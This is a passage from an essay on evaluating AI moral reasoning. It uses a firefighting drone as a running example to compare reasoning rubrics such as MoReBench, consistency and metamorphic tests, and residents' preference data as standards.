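People who disagree about whether to spray may still agree that a good decision must take account of the neighbour's well. Some researchers therefore score a system's reasoning. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 53 people trained in moral philosophy write scoring rubrics for 1,000 moral dilemmas. Each rubric has at least 20 criteria, such as identifying a relevant consideration or justifying a trade-off, for a total of 23,018. The writers weighted each criterion from −3 (a serious fault) to +3 (essential), and a second expert reviewed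 each rubric. A language model then judges which criteria a piece of reasoning meets.

Chiu and colleagues checked that the rubrics don't favour one conclusion. For 30 dilemmas, some experts wrote high-quality arguments for one action and others wrote them for the alternative. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within what chance would produce. This neutrality is an advantage where several conclusions are defensible. But it also means a drone's designers could score equally well with a good argument for spraying or a good argument for waiting, even if one would be a terrible mistake.

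The researchers then scored the intermediate reasoning of 14 language models on 500 of the dilemmas. On average the models met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about integrating conflicting considerations logically.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that such results underestimate the models. They asked models to write a rubric for each dilemma, as the human experts had done. On 100 dilemmas, the rubrics from three leading models captured 84% to 89% of the content of the human ones, whereas the same models' ordinary answers had scored 68% to 72%. By their count, considerations found only in the models' rubrics also outnumbered those found only in the human rubrics by 2.26 to 1.

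A model that can list the relevant considerations may still be unable to weigh them. Zhu and Lazar's measure also doesn't separate strong models from weak ones. Llama 3.1 8B, whose ordinary answers scored only 53.5%, captured 86% of the human rubrics, more than the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. This suggests that a model can do well on the measure by producing a long list of plausible considerations.

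Zhu and Lazar's most important finding for evaluators concerns the human rubrics, 44% of which they judged to break MoReBench's own requirement that criteria be general. When they rewrote these rubrics to comply, the same model answers scored an average of 18.4 percentage points higher.

### Noticing what matters

People have to notice what is morally important in a case before they can weigh it. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested this ability. In the first, six language models and members of the public answered questions about 12 moral cases from earlier research, and the researchers kept the best human answer to each case. Then 590 raters compared the answers in pairs and judged, among other things, which one better identified the morally important features. Four of the six models did significantly better than the public.

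The second experiment used 586 raters and 12 new cases in which irrelevant details surrounded the important features. This time no model did significantly better than the public at identifying those features, and three did significantly worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with a Bradley-Terry score 0.35 below the public's, which means raters would prefer its answer to the public's about 41% of the time. Published cases may make systems look better than they are, because an author has already removed the irrelevant details.

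Professional philosophers also took part in the second experiment and did no better than the public. This would count against expert authority if ordinary raters can recognise expert moral reasoning, but the experiment couldn't test whether they can because it used their judgement as the standard.

In *Position* (2026), Aidan Kierans and colleagues argue that such evaluations concentrate on values and neglect norms, the principles that determine what a value requires in a particular case. Treating harm as important doesn't settle what a system should do, since a utilitarian and a Kantian can both care about harm and still disagree about sacrificing one person to save five. They object that MoReBench can reward a model for mentioning a consideration without using it. They also argue that without a clear account of how each moral theory applies, an evaluator can't tell whether a model misunderstood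 a principle or misapplied it.

*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing this. Its benchmark scores how well a model derives a specific instruction from an abstract value such as loyalty, and how well it then checks the likely consequences of each action against that instruction. Scores varied considerably between models. But even a perfect test of whether a system applies a theory correctly would not settle which theory the drone should follow.

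Human judgement is therefore still the standard in all these tests, because experts write the rubrics, raters compare the answers, and someone chooses the theory. Writing a rubric should be easier than giving a verdict, though, since a list of relevant considerations should be less controversial than a decision to spray.

In practice, the drone may produce no reasoning to score. Companies behind closed language models tend to release only summaries of the intermediate reasoning, and a good explanation doesn't prove that the system acted on it.

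### Checking that irrelevant details make no difference

Changing an irrelevant detail can expose errors in the drone's choices, just as rewording a question can expose errors in residents' answers. Suppose an engineer simulates each of 200 fires twice, changing only the colour of the roofs. In 30 of the pairs, the drone sprays in one run and waits in the other. If roof colour is morally irrelevant and each fire has one right response, one choice in each of those 30 pairs was wrong. The engineer then knows, without an answer key, that at least 30 of the 400 choices were wrong, but she can't tell which ones.

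The other 170 pairs prove much less, because the drone made the same choice both times and could have been right twice or wrong twice. Its overall accuracy could be anything from 7.5% to 92.5%. A drone that always waits would pass the test perfectly, and its accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of this kind. They generated 1,000 short moral cases and added irrelevant material: an emotional story before the case, extra details within it, or an unrelated earlier conversation. Eight language models listed the morally relevant features of each version. A program then measured how similar the lists were in meaning, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

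Each model's average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases, so the models mostly kept to the same subject despite the distractions. But the added material often changed how many features they listed. The researchers think the added material affected the format more than the moral content, but acknowledge that their measure may be too coarse to detect some real changes. If a model repeated nine features but left out the child in the garden the second time, the two lists would probably still score as very similar.

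They also say that stability is necessary but not sufficient for moral sensitivity, because a model that gave the same generic list every time would get a perfect score. They rely on earlier studies that compared models with people to support the claim that models identify the right features in the undisturbed cases.

Consistency tests also depend on a moral judgement about which details are irrelevant. Two experts reviewed a sample of the details added in the 2026 study and agreed almost completely that they were irrelevant. Roof colour is just as easy to judge, but a resident's age is harder, since Germany's ethics commission wanted cars to ignore age and most visitors to the Moral Machine didn't. An engineer who varies residents' ages and counts every changed decision as an error sides with the commission.

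The engineer can catch the drone that always waits by also testing changes that should matter. For example, if spraying is right when a fire threatens one house, it should still be right when the same fire threatens three. Testers call such relations between cases metamorphic properties, and Akintunde and colleagues suggest using them when stakeholders' examples are too few or conflict too much to build a complete ethical model. These tests can show that the drone favors spraying more when more houses are at risk, but not that it gives the number of houses the right weight.

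### Where preference data add something

Each standard reveals some errors that others would miss, and each depends on judgements that it can't check.

| Standard | What it can reveal | What the evaluator assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Expert verdicts | Choices that trained people reject, with their reasons | She can identify the experts, and they don't share the same mistakes |
| Rules and law | Clear violations, including popular ones | The rules are right, and someone has ranked them where they conflict |
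| Reasoning rubrics | Missed considerations and unsupported conclusions | The rubric lists what matters, and the stated reasoning explains the choice |
| Consistency tests | Decisions that depend on irrelevant details | She knows which details are irrelevant |
| Preference data | Choices that the people affected oppose, and how far they disagree | The answers record what she needs, and a bridge premise connects them with what is right or acceptable |

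The claim that no available standard is better than preference data is therefore too broad. A law against poisoning reservoirs is a better standard than a survey for fires near reservoirs, and a consistency test is better at revealing that the drone responds to roof colour. A formula fitted to residents' choices could even hide that problem if the engineer left out roof colour.

The claim is much more plausible for trade-offs within the law. Neither rules nor consistency tests determine how much contaminated soil is worth accepting to save a house. A rubric can require the drone's designers to consider that question, but it doesn't provide the answer. Ethicists can offer one, but their training gives them no special knowledge of what a garden means to the family that grows food in it. Residents can tell the department what they stand to lose, how they would weigh one loss against another,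 and whether they would accept a given compromise. A survey can also show how evenly residents are divided, which a single expert's verdict would not show.

This supports using preference data for part of a test. Suppose the law settles what the drone should do in 30 of 100 fires, and ethicists with opposed theories agree on another 10 for reasons that residents can examine. The department could score the drone against those 40 answers and use residents' informed preferences for the other 60. If residents split almost evenly on 20 of the 60, the department could publish the split and leave those fires unscored. Officials residents can vote out would then have to decide whether the drone's choices in those fires are acceptable.
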